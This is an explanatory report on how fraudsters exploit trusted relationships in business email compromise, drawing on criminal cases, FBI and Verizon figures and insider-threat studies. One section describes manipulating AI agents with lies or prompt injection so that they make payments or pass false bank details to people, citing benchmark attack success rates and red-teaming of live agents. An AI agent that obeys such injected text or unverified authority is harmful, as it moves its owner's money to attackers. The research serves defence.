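# How trusted human relationships become attack surfaces for AI-directed manipulation

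## How an attacker can use someone the target already trusts

Social engineering gets people to act against their own interest, or their organisation's, by deceiving them rather than by breaking software. The US standards agency NIST lists several definitions in its glossary entry *social engineering*. The narrowest covers only tricking someone into revealing information such as a password. The broadest includes fraud and unauthorised access, and describes an attacker who associates with the victim "to gain confidence and trust".

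Building trust from nothing is slow, but an attacker can instead use a relationship that already exists. Most people and firms have trusted parties, which are people, organisations or software agents whose requests they normally act on without checking each one. Examples include a regular supplier, a finance director and a bank. An attacker who cannot persuade the target directly can pose as the trusted party (impersonation), take control of its account (takeover), or get the real party to pass on or carry out the request without knowing it is false (enlistment).

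Much of the evidence concerns business email compromise (BEC), a fraud in which an attacker poses as an executive, colleague or supplier by email to redirect a payment or obtain data. Victims reported $3 billion in BEC losses to the FBI for 2025. Researchers define BEC differently, so figures from different sources may cover different crimes. According to *Targeted Attacks* (2023), several publications treat it as spear phishing (deceptive email aimed at particular individuals) in a business setting. *High Precision Detection of Business Email Compromise* (Cidon, Gavish and colleagues, 2019) covers only outsiders who pose as an employee, which excludes fake suppliers and hijacked accounts.

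Most of these frauds depend on pretexting, a form of social engineering in which the attacker invents a situation, such as an audit, a lost phone or a change of bank, to make a request seem normal. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* found pretexting in 6% of breaches and phishing in 16%.

### Why familiar requests go unchecked

People mostly believe what others tell them, and the communication researcher Timothy Levine argues in *Truth Default Theory (TDT)* that they are right to. According to the theory, people believe a message unless something triggers suspicion, and without a trigger they do not even consider that it might be false. This habit works because most people are honest most of the time, but it leaves people open to the occasional liar. A general warning may not be enough to overcome it. In Levine's first deception experiment, published in 1990, even participants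 whom the researchers had made highly suspicious still leaned towards belief. *Five Reasons Why I Am Skeptical That Indirect or Unconscious Lie Detection Is Superior to Direct Deception Detection* adds that passive belief makes efficient cooperation possible, especially within in-groups, which colleagues and long-standing suppliers resemble.

Checking every message would take a lot of time. Levine's IAI essay *When to believe lies* calls assessing every incoming piece of information "an unthinkable burden", and rough arithmetic supports this for email. Cidon and colleagues, who worked with the security company Barracuda Networks, found that fewer than one email in 50,000 in their data was a business email compromise (BEC) attack. At that rate, someone who receives a hundred emails a day would wait, on average, at least two working years for one. If confirming each email took two minutes,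 staff would spend more than 1,600 hours, most of a working year, for every attack they caught.

That calculation assumes the firm checks everything. Requests to change a supplier's bank details are rare, and a payment fraudster has to make one, so the share of frauds among them must be far higher than one in 50,000. These requests are few enough for a firm to check. But when a message comes from a familiar name, the recipient has little reason to treat it as one that needs checking.

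Checking can also embarrass the person who does it. *Synthetic Trust Attacks* (Ashraf, 2026) discusses a fraud in Hong Kong in January 2024. A finance employee joined a video conference with what looked like familiar colleagues and authorised transfers of about HK$200 million. The colleagues were pre-recorded fakes. In Ashraf's reading, breaking off a confidential call to verify who was on it would have looked unprofessional. This is one practitioner's interpretation, but it fits with how awkward it is in an ordinary office to ask the boss to prove who they are.

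### One false invoice, sent three ways

Suppose a furniture maker buys about £40,000 of oak a month from a firm called Marlow Timber. Priya, in accounts, has handled Marlow's invoices for six years, and her usual contact there is Tom, the bookkeeper. An attacker wants the next payment and always uses the same pretext, that Marlow has changed banks.

In the impersonation version, the email comes from an address that resembles Tom's, with "rn" in place of the "m" in Marlow. Cidon and colleagues describe this trick and note that many email programs do not display the sender's address, so even an unrelated address will fool some recipients. The attacker needs no access to Marlow's systems, and may only need to know that Marlow supplies the firm and roughly when it sends its bills. A telephone call imitating Tom's voice would also be impersonation. Deception by telephone or voice message is usually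 called voice phishing.

In the takeover version, the attacker has got into Tom's real mailbox. The request comes from the right address, perhaps as a reply in the thread about last month's delivery, and the attacker can see how Tom writes and which invoices are outstanding. *Detecting and Characterizing Lateral Phishing at Scale* (Ho, Cidon and colleagues, 2019) studies a closely related fraud, lateral phishing, in which an attacker sends deceptive email from a hijacked account, often to the account holder's contacts. The attack benefits from the trust that both people and mail filters place in the account.

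Enlistment brings in a third person. The attacker writes to Dana, who works in purchasing and talks to Marlow every week. Dana believes the message and forwards it to Priya with a note asking her to update the details before Friday's payments. The request comes from a real colleague's account, and Dana will vouch for it if asked. The attacker still has to deceive Dana first, by impersonation or takeover, so enlistment adds a step to those routes rather than replacing them. The extra step helps the attacker because Priya, who can move the money, never deals with them directly. She also has less reason to look for anything odd in the original message when it appears below Dana's note.

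### The right channel, the right person, the right intention

When Priya sees a familiar name on a request, she is likely to assume that it came through a channel the person really uses, that this person sent it, and that they intend what it will bring about. Questioning each assumption separately lets her distinguish the routes an attacker could take.

| Version of the request | Right channel? | Right person? | Does that person intend this? |
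|---|---|---|---|
| Lookalike address (impersonation) | No | No | No |
| Tom's hijacked mailbox (takeover) | Yes | No | No |
| Dana forwards it (enlistment) | Yes | Yes | No: Dana wants Marlow paid, not a stranger |

Comparing the sender's address with the one on file exposes the lookalike address but not the hijacked mailbox. If the recipient writes back to ask Tom whether the message is genuine, the attacker may answer. Of the 154 hijacked accounts that Ho and colleagues examined, 107 received at least one reply from a recipient, and in 27 of those cases the attacker wrote back with false reassurance. A confirmation from the same mailbox is therefore very weak evidence that the message is genuine.

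Dana's case is harder because checking with Dana falsely reassures Priya. Dana did send the message and will honestly say so if Priya asks her in person, but her honesty doesn't show what the person at Marlow intended. Priya needs independent verification, which means confirming the request with Marlow itself through a channel the requester did not supply and does not control.

A request can get a "yes" to all three questions and still be unauthorized. The real Tom, writing from his own account, might really want future payments sent elsewhere but have no authority at Marlow to order it. *Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (Boots, 2026) makes this point about software agents that work together. A peer can be who it claims to be and still lack the evidence or the authority to justify its request. Boots therefore judges separately who is communicating, what supports their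 claims, and whether the user has permitted the action. Boots also connects the problem to what Hardy, writing about computer security in 1988, called the "confused deputy", an intermediary with legitimate powers whom someone else induces to misuse them. Priya is in that position because she can move the furniture maker's money and the attacker cannot.

### Three places for AI in the fraud

A criminal could carry out the Marlow fraud by picking the target, directing the conversation, and using an AI model to imitate Tom's writing or clone his voice. ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026) reports a similar allegation on a large scale. Three people face charges over an alleged scheme to use AI to impersonate corporate executives and attorneys and steal about $129 million.

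An AI system can also run the deception itself. A person may set the goal, but the system writes to Priya, answers her doubts and decides when to press her. Ashraf cites an experiment, *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, in which a scam agent built on a language model got 46% of people to comply with its request after week-long conversations, against 18% for human operators. The result is suggestive, but it comes second-hand from a practitioner's preprint, and the experiment modelled romance scams, in which the scammer builds a new relationship instead of exploiting an existing one. Automation probably makes the most difference by reducing the labour involved. In Ho and colleagues' 2018 mailbox data, only a quarter of the hijackers who received replies reassured a doubter. An attacker whose system can answer every message with little extra work has no reason to leave doubters unanswered.

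The deceived party may be an AI agent, a language model that can take actions with tools such as email, browsers and payment accounts. Its owner is the person or organisation it acts for. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) uses "owner" slightly more narrowly, for the human operator who sets the agent up and can change or revoke its permissions. Everyone else who interacts with the agent is a non-owner, whatever name appears on their messages. This is the same problem Priya faced, and the paper states that "displayed identity should not be conflated with verified authority."

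If the furniture maker gives such an agent access to its accounts inbox and its bank, the attacker no longer has to fool Priya. *SEA* (He, Han et al., 2026), a benchmark for this situation, points out that an attacker can manipulate the agent instead of its user. The agent might make the payment itself. It might also put the new bank details into a summary for Priya, who approves them because its summaries have always been accurate. In that case, the agent has the role that Dana had in the enlistment version.

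An attacker can manipulate an AI agent with a plain lie, as with a person, or with prompt injection, which is text placed in material an AI system reads so that the system treats it as an instruction. In their tests, He and colleagues first use the lie alone, then add embedded instructions as a separate condition. The two methods can overlap. Boots notes that a report uses both if it falsely claims the user's approval and tells the agent to proceed. The attacker can also be an AI system. In the SEA tests, one language model plays the fraudster and another plays the agent that guards the user's money.

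### What the evidence can show

Criminal cases show most fully how a particular fraud worked, including who posed as whom and where the money went. But they cover only schemes that were discovered, and before a verdict they give mainly the prosecution's account. Complaint statistics cover a wider range of fraud. The *2025 IC3 Report* (2026), from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, puts total reported losses above $20 billion and ranks business email compromise (BEC) second, behind investment fraud. AARP, the American organisation for older people, says such figures are probably a fraction of the true total because so much fraud goes unreported.

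Complaints are an especially poor guide to the role of AI, since victims can report only what they noticed. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that the FBI put 2025 BEC losses involving AI-generated emails and voice cloning at just over $30 million, or about 1% of all reported BEC losses. The bureau said that its figures for AI could be understated. Priya can't tell from a well-written email whether a model wrote it, so the 1% is better read as the share that somebody recognised.

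Researchers can use mailbox records to find attacks that nobody reported and compare them with harmless emails. Ho and colleagues found 1,902 lateral phishing emails among 113 million messages from 92 organisations. They chose 23 of those organisations from firms that had reported such attacks, which raises the count. Their detector looked for messages with links and considered how many people received them, so it could miss a request to change bank details sent to one person. Mailbox records also leave out any phone calls that followed.

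Incident collections cover many cases in little depth. Verizon draws on almost a hundred contributors and more than 22,000 confirmed breaches, but often lacks the details of individual cases. It also counts an incident as a breach only if disclosure of data is confirmed, so if Priya pays the false invoice and no data leaks, Verizon would not count the fraud as a breach.

These records can't show how much the familiar name contributed, because nobody knows what Priya would have done with the same request from a stranger. Measuring that requires an experiment that varies the sender and keeps the request the same. Field tests on real employees come closest to working conditions, and simulations offer more control. Simulations with AI agents usually report an attack success rate, the share of test attacks that end in a forbidden payment, disclosure or action. The money and relationships in these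 simulations are invented, and the results date quickly because each rate describes particular models at a particular time. In tests by He and colleagues, rates on Chinese-language tasks ranged from 16.9% to 84.3%, depending on the model. *Multimodal-SEA* (2026), a follow-up in which attackers can also use media such as images, reports 8.9% for the newer Claude Opus 5 on one of its task sets. The tests differ too much for the gap between these rates to measure progress.

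In red-teaming, researchers try to break a working system. Shapira and colleagues, for example, had twenty researchers probe a handful of live agents for two weeks. One successful attack under realistic conditions proves that a weakness exists, but it doesn't show how often an ordinary attacker would succeed.

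## Business email compromise: criminal cases, loss figures and mailbox records

On 5 November 2026, federal prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed an indictment accusing three men of taking more than $129 million from companies around the world. The alleged frauds were a form of business email compromise (BEC) that impersonated two trusted people instead of one. Impostors contacted an employee who could move money, posing first as the company's chief executive and then as a lawyer at a large international firm. Police in Spain and Britain arrested the men between June and September, and *CEO-spoofing scammers indicted for using AI* (Greig, 2026) reports that American requests for their extradition are pending. No court has yet tested the evidence, so what follows is the prosecution's account.

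### The chief executive and the lawyer

ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (2026) reports that the alleged scheme ran from July 2024 to February 2026. It typically began with an email that appeared to come from the chief executive and asked someone in the accounts department to help with a confidential transaction. A phone or video call followed, in which prosecutors say the group used AI to imitate the chief executive's voice and sometimes face. The supposed chief executive then referred the employee to a lawyer on the same deal, who gave the payment instructions.

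*Fake CEOs, stolen millions* (Edelson, 2026) describes an attempted fraud against a New York investment firm in October 2024. An employee received a message, apparently from the chief executive, about a deal that did not exist. It asked the employee to sign a nondisclosure agreement and contact a lawyer at a prominent firm. The employee authorised a transfer of $2.85 million, but the company's operations department stopped it.

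The supposed lawyer made the secrecy believable. A sudden demand for secrecy would seem odd from a boss, but it is routine from a lawyer handling a merger because real deals involve nondisclosure agreements. Once the employee had signed one, asking a colleague whether the request seemed genuine would have felt like a breach of contract. Woollacott (2026), in *Three charged after impersonating CEOs and attorneys*, reports that the defendant who mainly played the lawyers kept a handwritten script meant to persuade victims not to talk to fellow employees, but according to the Associated Press story published by ABC News, the script was meant to make the speaker sound like a real attorney. If Woollacott's version is right, the group saw the victim's colleagues as a danger, and the New York attempt suggests that this concern was justified.

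The lawyer also gave employees a false sense of independent confirmation. An employee who doubted the chief executive's call could raise those doubts with the lawyer, who would confirm everything. This wasn't an independent check, because the employee had got the lawyer's name from the supposed chief executive.

The lawyer was probably easier to impersonate than the chief executive. The employee might have heard the chief executive speak at company meetings, but few people in accounts know what a particular partner at an international law firm sounds like. Press accounts differ on whether the group used AI for the lawyer's role at all. Greig writes that they used it to look and sound like the lawyers, while the handwritten script suggests a man reading his lines. If a person with a script handled the long conversation and the bank details, AI's main contribution was an opening call that made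 the rest believable.

Prosecutors list six victims: hospital systems in Missouri and California, a Rhode Island bank, a British financial technology company, a Massachusetts mutual fund company and a Florida pet food company. According to ABC News, each lost between $2.7 million and $11.6 million. Those losses total $31.9 million, a quarter of the alleged total. A trial would need to examine how investigators know that the voices were synthetic and whether the employees would have paid without them.

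### The Arup video call

The Hong Kong fraud of January 2024, which Ashraf uses to show how awkward checking can be, followed a similar plan with different supporting roles. Arup, a British engineering firm, confirmed in May 2024 that it was the victim and had lost about $25 million. According to the Hong Kong police, an employee first received a message about a secret transaction that seemed to come from the company's chief financial officer in Britain. The employee suspected phishing but stopped doubting when the finance chief seemed to be on the video conference too. The employee made 15 transfers to five bank accounts and discovered the fraud only after contacting head office.

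The employee was right to doubt the email, but tried to settle that doubt by joining a call that the fraudsters had arranged. The New York employees allegedly made a similar mistake with the lawyer. In both frauds, the attackers expected suspicion and supplied something to relieve it.

At Arup, the reassurance came from familiar faces, so the attackers needed usable footage of several people. A meeting built from recordings also leaves little room for questions, so it works best if the victim mostly listens. The alleged New York method required imitating only one familiar person, and someone who could improvise answered the questions. That would be easier to repeat against many companies, which fits the Associated Press report that the defendants targeted thousands of them. Two cases are too few to establish a trend, and the Arup account rests largely on what the police and the company chose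 to disclose.

### Fraud from a supplier's real mailbox

A request to wire millions for a secret deal is unusual, however convincing the caller's voice is. Supplier fraud avoids this problem because customers expect suppliers to ask for money. When the attacker controls the supplier's real mailbox, almost everything about the request can be genuine.

Published cases follow much the same course. The attacker gets into a mailbox at the supplier, often with a password that someone there typed into a fake login page, and at first only reads the mail. When a large payment is near, the attacker writes to the customer about new bank details, as in the Marlow example. Some attackers delete or hide the replies so the mailbox's owner does not see them. The customer then pays a genuine invoice for goods it received, in the right amount and on the right day, but into the wrong account. The two companies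 may not notice until the supplier asks why it has not been paid.

Mail systems check senders, but the checks cover less than most recipients suppose. The Sender Policy Framework (SPF) lets a domain's owner publish a list of the servers that may send its mail. DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) has the sending server sign each message, and the receiving server checks the signature against a key that the domain's owner has published. DMARC ties these results to the domain in the visible "From" line and lets the owner specify what should happen to mail that fails. Together, these standards make it hard for a stranger to send a message from somewhere else using Marlow Timber's exact address.

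A message from Tom's hijacked mailbox passes all three checks. It leaves through Marlow's mail server with Marlow's signature, so the receiving system correctly identifies Marlow's domain as the sender. The checks don't test who was using the mailbox. A message from the lookalike address, with "rn" for "m", can also pass, because an attacker who registers a domain can publish valid records for it. The system then correctly identifies the lookalike domain as the sender, and Priya has to notice that it is the wrong domain.

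The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) briefly describes three cases, two of which are connected. In March 2025, an elderly buyer in Missouri was about to complete a property purchase when an email arrived with instructions to wire more than $1.3 million to a fraudulent account. It appeared to come from the title company, the firm that handles ownership records and payments in an American house sale. The bureau calls it a "compromised email", which suggests, but does not establish, that a mailbox was hijacked. Investigators had the account frozen and found wires from other victims in it.

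A month later, a city government in Oregon lost over $6 million to a BEC fraud, and the money went to the same account. Because of the earlier freeze, the receiving bank asked the city's bank whether the instructions were valid. They were not, and the city's bank issued a recall. The receiving bank's check relied on its record of the destination account and didn't require anyone to judge whether the email looked right.

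In the third case, from August 2025, home buyers wired more than $449,000 after an email from someone posing as their lawyers. The buyers told their bank, and the real lawyers tried and failed to reach the receiving bank. The FBI's recovery team then got through and found the full sum still there. The report presents these cases as successes, and they are not typical. Across 3,900 attempted thefts of all kinds in 2025, the team froze $679 million out of $1.16 billion, or 58%, and that includes only cases that reached the team in time to be worth trying.

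The owner of the Missouri account was also a victim. Fraudsters running an overpayment scam, in which a person receives money and must pass most of it on, had told the owner to send $1 million to Hong Kong. Attackers enlist people at the receiving end of the fraud because they need somebody respectable to hold the money for a few days. The Justice Department describes the same practice in a Brooklyn case against four defendants, whose alleged BEC and romance frauds caused more than $50 million in losses. It says the group sometimes moved funds through unsuspecting middlemen, including other victims and escrow attorneys, who hold money for the parties to a deal. Unlike the lawyers whom the Manhattan defendants allegedly invented, these attorneys were real and, according to prosecutors, did not know what they were handling.

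### What victims reported in 2025

The FBI's definition of BEC covers fraud against individuals as well as companies, and it includes hijacked phone numbers and virtual meetings as well as email, so a fraud like Arup's would qualify. The table gives the FBI's figures for three years and for complaints that mention AI, which it has reported separately for the first time. The averages are total losses divided by the number of complaints.

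| Complaints to the FBI | Number | Reported losses | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEC, 2023 | 21,489 | $2.95 billion | $137,000 |
| BEC, 2024 | 21,442 | $2.77 billion | $129,000 |
| BEC, 2025 | 24,768 | $3.05 billion | $123,000 |
| BEC mentioning AI, 2025 | 135 | $30.3 million | $224,000 |
| All types mentioning AI, 2025 | 22,364 | $893 million | $40,000 |

Business email compromise made up about 2.5% of complaints in 2025 but nearly 15% of losses. A false payment instruction earns a criminal far more than most other frauds, which helps explain why attackers will spend weeks reading a supplier's mail.

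The three-year trend gives little support to the idea that AI has already transformed this crime. BEC losses rose by 10% between 2024 and 2025, while reported losses from all internet crime rose by 26%, and the average BEC loss fell in both 2024 and 2025. But AI could also explain the falling average. If it reduces the effort each attempt takes, criminals can target smaller firms, which would raise the number of complaints and lower the average loss. Complaints did rise by almost 16% in 2025. The figures fit both readings, and choosing between them would require more years of data.

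Of the 24,768 BEC complaints, 135 (about 0.5%) mention AI, and they account for about 1% of BEC losses. Investment scams make up most of the losses in the AI category, at $632 million of $893 million.

The FBI's AI label depends on what victims notice, so 1% is probably too low, although some victims may also blame AI for an email that a person wrote. Uneven detection may help explain the high average loss among the 135 complaints, since companies that lose a great deal tend to investigate, which makes them more likely to discover a synthetic voice. With so few cases, however, one or two very large losses could produce the same average.

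The bureau's tables may also undercount AI-related BEC. Their breakdown of AI complaints by type of crime adds up to 13,496 complaints and about $799 million in losses, both well short of the totals. Even if all of the missing $95 million belonged to BEC, the AI share of BEC losses would rise only to about 4%, so this gap alone cannot account for a large undercount.

The Manhattan case is harder to reconcile with the official figure. If the $129 million that the group allegedly took using AI imitation was spread evenly over the scheme's 20 months, about $77 million fell in 2025. That is two and a half times the AI-linked BEC losses that the FBI recorded from all complainants that year. The losses may not have been spread evenly, and some victims were abroad and may never have complained to an American agency. Others may have complained without mentioning AI because they did not yet know it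 had been used. The charges are also unproven. Still, if prosecutors are even roughly right, the official 1% is best treated as a minimum.

### Inside the hijacked accounts

Complaints describe frauds after the event and from the victim's side. Ho and colleagues, in their 2019 study of lateral phishing, had access to the messages attackers sent. Those messages date from 2018, before criminals had capable language models, so the study mainly records how hijackers behaved when a person had to put some effort into every tailored message.

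The researchers trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, to pick out phishing among ordinary messages from employees. It checked whether the sender normally wrote to that group of recipients, whether the text contained phrases common in phishing, and whether the link led to a site that few people visited, on the web generally or within that organisation. The classifier raised fewer than four false alarms for every million messages. The researchers identified the 154 hijacked accounts by combining its detections with attacks that users had reported.

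Of the 92 organisations, 69 were selected at random, and about one in seven of those suffered at least one lateral phishing attack in seven months. That is a high rate, given that the attacker must first take over an account.

To estimate success, the researchers looked for recipients whose own accounts later sent similar phishing emails. By this measure, about 11% of the hijackers captured at least one more account in the same organisation. The chance that any one recipient gave in was far smaller, because the attacks reached more than 100,000 people. The 11% is a lower bound, because the researchers would have missed any attacker who used a second account only to read mail or redirect an invoice.

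The hijackers made surprisingly little use of the relationships behind the accounts they had broken into. Just over half chose recipients with some connection to the account, such as colleagues or recent contacts, and many of the rest wrote to as many addresses as they could. The text was tailored to the particular organisation in only about 7% of the attacks. Most messages used a generic story about a shared document or a problem with an account. The attackers used the sender's name and address but ignored years of correspondence from which they could have learned what to write.

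The most likely explanation is effort: a person needs hours to read a stranger's mailbox closely enough to write a convincing message, and sending a generic message to thousands of people evidently worked well enough. A language model can read the mailbox in minutes, so the 7% is the figure most likely to be out of date, although the study cannot show by how much. The experiments with AI attackers test whether a model can write such messages, but they do not prove that criminals now use models this way. More recent public figures mostly count breaches or complaints, and few cover what hijackers wrote or to whom.

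### What breach reports add

Verizon's 2026 report, the most recent large set of breach figures, covers October 2024 to November 2025. In that period, 62% of breaches involved a human element, up from 60% the year before. That category includes ordinary mistakes as well as deception, so 62% is not the share of breaches in which somebody was tricked. Social engineering, a closer measure, was the main pattern in 16% of breaches according to the report's text and 17% according to its cover chart. The share was about the same in the previous edition and 22% in the one before that.

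Part of that decline is relative. Exploiting software flaws is now the most common way for attackers to get in, accounting for 31% of breaches, and as that share grows the others shrink. A smaller percentage does not mean fewer people were deceived, especially since the data include a record number of breaches.

Verizon found pretexting in 6% of breaches and describes it as a growing route to ransomware and extortion, often by telephone. However, TechTarget reports that the 6% is unchanged from the previous edition and that Verizon has separated pretexting from the misuse of stolen credentials. The attention pretexting gets this year is therefore at least partly due to a change in how Verizon presents the data.

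The telephone seems to help attackers. In phishing simulations, where companies send harmless fake attacks to their own staff, the median success rate for calls and text messages was 40% higher than for email in relative terms (a rate of 10% would become 14%). The figures for calls and texts come from only 35 campaigns. People may find a voice more convincing, or they may have had years of training about email and none about calls, and the comparison can't separate these causes.

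Verizon reports that 48% of breaches involved a third party, an increase of 60% on the previous year. This category covers far more than deception, so the figure doesn't show how often attackers exploited a victim's trust in a supplier or partner. ASIS, an association of security professionals, quotes Alex Pinto, who leads the Verizon research, as saying that the 2025 figure "includes software vulnerabilities" because a firm's choice of vendor affects whether it is vulnerable. A company that loses data through a flawed file-transfer program has therefore suffered a third-party breach, even if no attacker contacted any of its employees.

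The remedies that Verizon tracks under this heading also suggest that the trust involved is mostly technical, between companies' systems. Verizon tracks how quickly third parties fix weak passwords and missing login protections on their cloud accounts, and only 23% had fully fixed the missing protections. Such weaknesses can lead to fraud through a supplier's mailbox, so the category overlaps with takeover. But the published percentage for the category does not separate vendors whose software had a flaw from vendors whose bookkeeper's account was used to write to a customer.

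### Frauds and attempts missing from the figures

Each source's rules for what it counts also affect the trusted-party cases in particular. The FBI assigns each complaint a single crime type, and property fraud is a separate type from BEC, with 12,368 complaints and $275 million in losses in 2025. If a buyer wires a deposit to someone posing as a solicitor, the complaint might be counted under either type, depending on how an analyst reads it. Some victims also file more than one complaint, and a firm that has paid someone posing as its chief executive has obvious reasons not to report it.

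Court cases are more detailed, but prosecutors choose them partly for what they can prove. Bank transfers and cryptocurrency purchases leave records, so indictments are precise about where the money went. They are much vaguer about why the employee believed the caller, because the charge does not depend on it. Many fraud cases end in guilty pleas, so the victim may never describe the conversation in public.

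Mailbox data would have captured little of the alleged Manhattan scheme, because some of the opening messages came through an electronic signature service such as DocuSign and most of the persuasion took place in calls. Ho and colleagues also studied only customers of one security company, Barracuda, who may differ from organisations that don't buy such a service.

A larger gap in all three kinds of record is failed attempts. The New York investment firm's narrow escape is public only because prosecutors later charged somebody. The Manhattan indictment is unusual in giving some idea of how many other attempts failed, because it puts the number of targets in the thousands. The six itemised victims lost an average of $5.3 million each, and at that rate about two dozen companies would account for the whole $129 million. Prosecutors may have picked out the largest losses, but even if the typical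 loss were a tenth of that size, only about 240 companies would have paid. On either estimate, most of the targets kept their money, and there is no public record of whether a colleague spoke up, a bank asked a question or the employee never replied.

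## Insider-threat studies: people with access who help without knowing it

Security researchers define an insider as anyone with legitimate access to an organisation's systems, data or money. The employees who sent money in the fraud cases were all insiders, but research on insiders began with people who meant to do harm. CERT, a research group at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, started with 150 cases of malicious insiders in the United States. Its *Common Sense Guide to Mitigating Insider Threats, Sixth Edition* (2018) draws on more than 1,500 cases. From 2013, CERT also studied unintentional insiders, who cause harm without meaning to.

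### Careless or deceived

CERT's definition of unintentional insiders covers employees, contractors and business partners who act "without malicious intent", whether they made a mistake, were deceived or knowingly broke a rule. The Software Engineering Institute's *Unintentional Insider Threats* (2014) describes an employee who worked late and emailed her company's quarterly forecasts to a trade journalist because her email program had filled in the wrong address. It also describes a doctor who gave login details to someone posing as the healthcare provider's IT department. A guard who knowingly skips badge checks and lets in an arsonist also counts as an unintentional insider.

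One way to separate carelessness from deception is to ask whether the action would have been acceptable if the request had been genuine. Dana was deceived but not careless when she forwarded the false bank details to Priya, because colleagues forward such messages all the time. The guard was careless, because skipping the checks breaks the rules no matter who is at the door. Some people are both, as the doctor was if the employer had told staff never to share passwords, even with IT.

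Investigators can easily mistake a deceived person for a careless one. A computer log records that an employee reset a password or opened a file, usually against some rule, but there is often no record of what a caller said to persuade them. Surveys can make the same error in how they categorize incidents. The security news site HSToday reported on a poll of 1,071 security staff in the United States and Germany, in which 70% of the Americans said that unintentional mistakes caused more incidents than malice. Its account lists falling for phishing among the habits of "careless employees", along with leaving confidential papers in plain view. The 70% figure therefore doesn't show how many of the mistakes involved an attacker.

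The label can affect which remedy a company chooses. A company that blames carelessness will probably discipline or retrain the employee. But if the employee followed normal procedure and was still deceived, the next person in the job is likely to be deceived too until the procedure changes.

In *Unintentional Insider Threat*, Greitzer, Strozer and colleagues analysed CERT's first set of 35 unintentional incidents and found that outsiders had deceived someone in only 17% of them. Accidental disclosure made up 49%, and lost, stolen or discarded records and devices made up the rest. By July 2014, the collection had grown to 110 cases, of which phishing and other social engineering accounted for 44 (40%). But CERT had deliberately searched for such cases in the meantime, so the increase doesn't show that deception had become more common.

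### Twenty-eight cases from the news

*Analysis of Unintentional Insider Threats Deriving from Social Engineering Exploits*, by Greitzer, Strozer and colleagues, also from 2014, is the study most directly about deceived insiders. The researchers found 28 cases through internet searches, 25 of them in news articles. Only three cases had more than one source. They also included attacks on an organisation's customers, though they acknowledged that customers are not strictly insiders.

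The researchers divided the cases into single-stage and multiple-stage attacks. In a single-stage attack, the attacker researches a target, sends a false message and uses what the victim gives away to steal or cause damage. In a multiple-stage attack, the attacker uses what the first victim gave away to deceive someone else. One group, for example, posed as a bank and wrote to many of its customers, then sent tailored messages to executives who probably had authority to make wire transfers. The victim knew that phishing emails were going around, and the researchers suggest that this may have made the victim more receptive to a false offer of help with security. The bank reversed 70% of the losses, and the victim's company recovered the rest by suing the bank.

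Greitzer and colleagues conclude from this model that defenders have several chances to stop an attack, because it has to succeed at every step. But success at one step can make the next one easier. In a case that CERT added later, political hackers phished employees of an online publication, then used the captured accounts to write to other employees, and eventually reached the publication's Twitter account. The second round of messages, known as lateral phishing, was more credible than the first because it came from colleagues' accounts.

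The researchers also drew a diagram of how a victim's belief might grow. Its central idea is confirmatory bias, the tendency to notice evidence that supports a decision already made and to play down the rest. This bias could help explain why an employee who has signed a false nondisclosure agreement goes on to authorise the payment. The diagram shows only which factors might increase or reduce others and contains no measurements, so it is a hypothesis about the 28 cases rather than a result from them.

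Most attacks in the larger collection probably had more than one stage, although CERT's two accounts give different counts. According to the Software Engineering Institute, 15 of the 44 social engineering cases were single-stage, so 29 (66%) had more than one stage. A shorter version, also titled *Unintentional Insider Threats*, counts 15 single-stage cases among just the 21 that didn't involve malicious software. Four of the other 23 were also single-stage, so by that count 25 cases (57%) had more than one stage.

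### Who gets deceived, and when

Greitzer and colleagues compared their cases with earlier research on why some people are easier to deceive. The table shows how little support each proposed factor had.

| Proposed factor | Earlier research | The 28 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Age | A survey of 1,001 people found those aged 18 to 25 most susceptible; other studies found no clear pattern | The researchers guessed ages from the victims' jobs |
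| Gender | Women were more susceptible in a role-playing survey; a university experiment on over 10,000 people found no significant difference | Too little information |
| Personality | Small studies linked susceptibility to neuroticism, trust and obedience to authority | No findings |
| Fatigue, stress and workload | Time pressure and heavy workloads increase errors in many kinds of work | Fatigue in at least one case, possible stress in another |
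| Training and policy | Users often ignore warnings about phishing | Many victims' employers had trained staff; most accounts said little about policy |

It is uncertain whether openness to new experience makes people more or less susceptible. The paper on the 28 cases cites research linking it with higher susceptibility, while Greitzer and colleagues cite a study in their earlier paper that links it with lower susceptibility. Workload is a more plausible factor, because a rushed person has less time to notice a strange address. But most of the evidence for it comes from research on accidents and human error in general, and the researchers found that security studies rarely mentioned organisational causes.

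Later studies tested a few of these factors on people at work. In *Exploring susceptibility to phishing in the workplace* (2018), Williams, Hinds and Joinson analysed responses to nine simulated phishing emails from about 62,000 employees. Emails that appealed to authority drew more clicks, although the emails will have differed in many other ways too. In *Phishing in Organizations* (2022), Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun reported a 15-month experiment on more than 14,000 employees. Gender alone did not predict who would fall for the emails, and the kind of computer work people did predicted this better than how much time they spent on it. Both studies used simulated emails, so it isn't clear that the same factors matter when a caller asks a clerk for help.

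### The Clorox help desk

Help desks are attractive targets because an attacker who persuades one to hand over a working login doesn't have to break into anything. In July 2025, Clorox, an American maker of cleaning products, sued Cognizant, the technology company it had paid to run its help desk since 2013, over a 2023 cyberattack that disrupted its business. The Record's *Clorox lawsuit says help-desk contractors handed over passwords in 2023 cyberattack* sets out Clorox's allegations call by call.

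According to Clorox, someone posing as an employee called the help desk on 11 August 2023 and asked for a new password for Okta, a service that manages logins. The help-desk agent asked the caller to connect to the company's private network first. The caller had no password for that either, so the agent reset both. The caller then said the employee's multi-factor authentication, an extra proof of identity at login, wasn't working, and the agent reset that too. In further calls that day, the caller got more resets and had the help desk change the phone number that received the employee's login codes.

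Clorox says its rules required agents to use an identity-checking tool or, if that was unavailable, to ask for the caller's username and manager's name. It alleges that the agent did neither and did not send the emails that should have alerted the employee and the manager. The attacker then used the first account to gather information about Clorox and chose a second employee, who worked in IT security. Two more calls to the help desk allegedly gave the attacker access to that employee's account, which had privileged access to the network. The attack followed the multiple-stage pattern that Greitzer and colleagues described, but in very little time.

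Clorox says it discovered the intrusion after three hours but still had to take its systems offline, pause manufacturing and process orders by hand. It puts the damage at $380 million, most of it in lost business.

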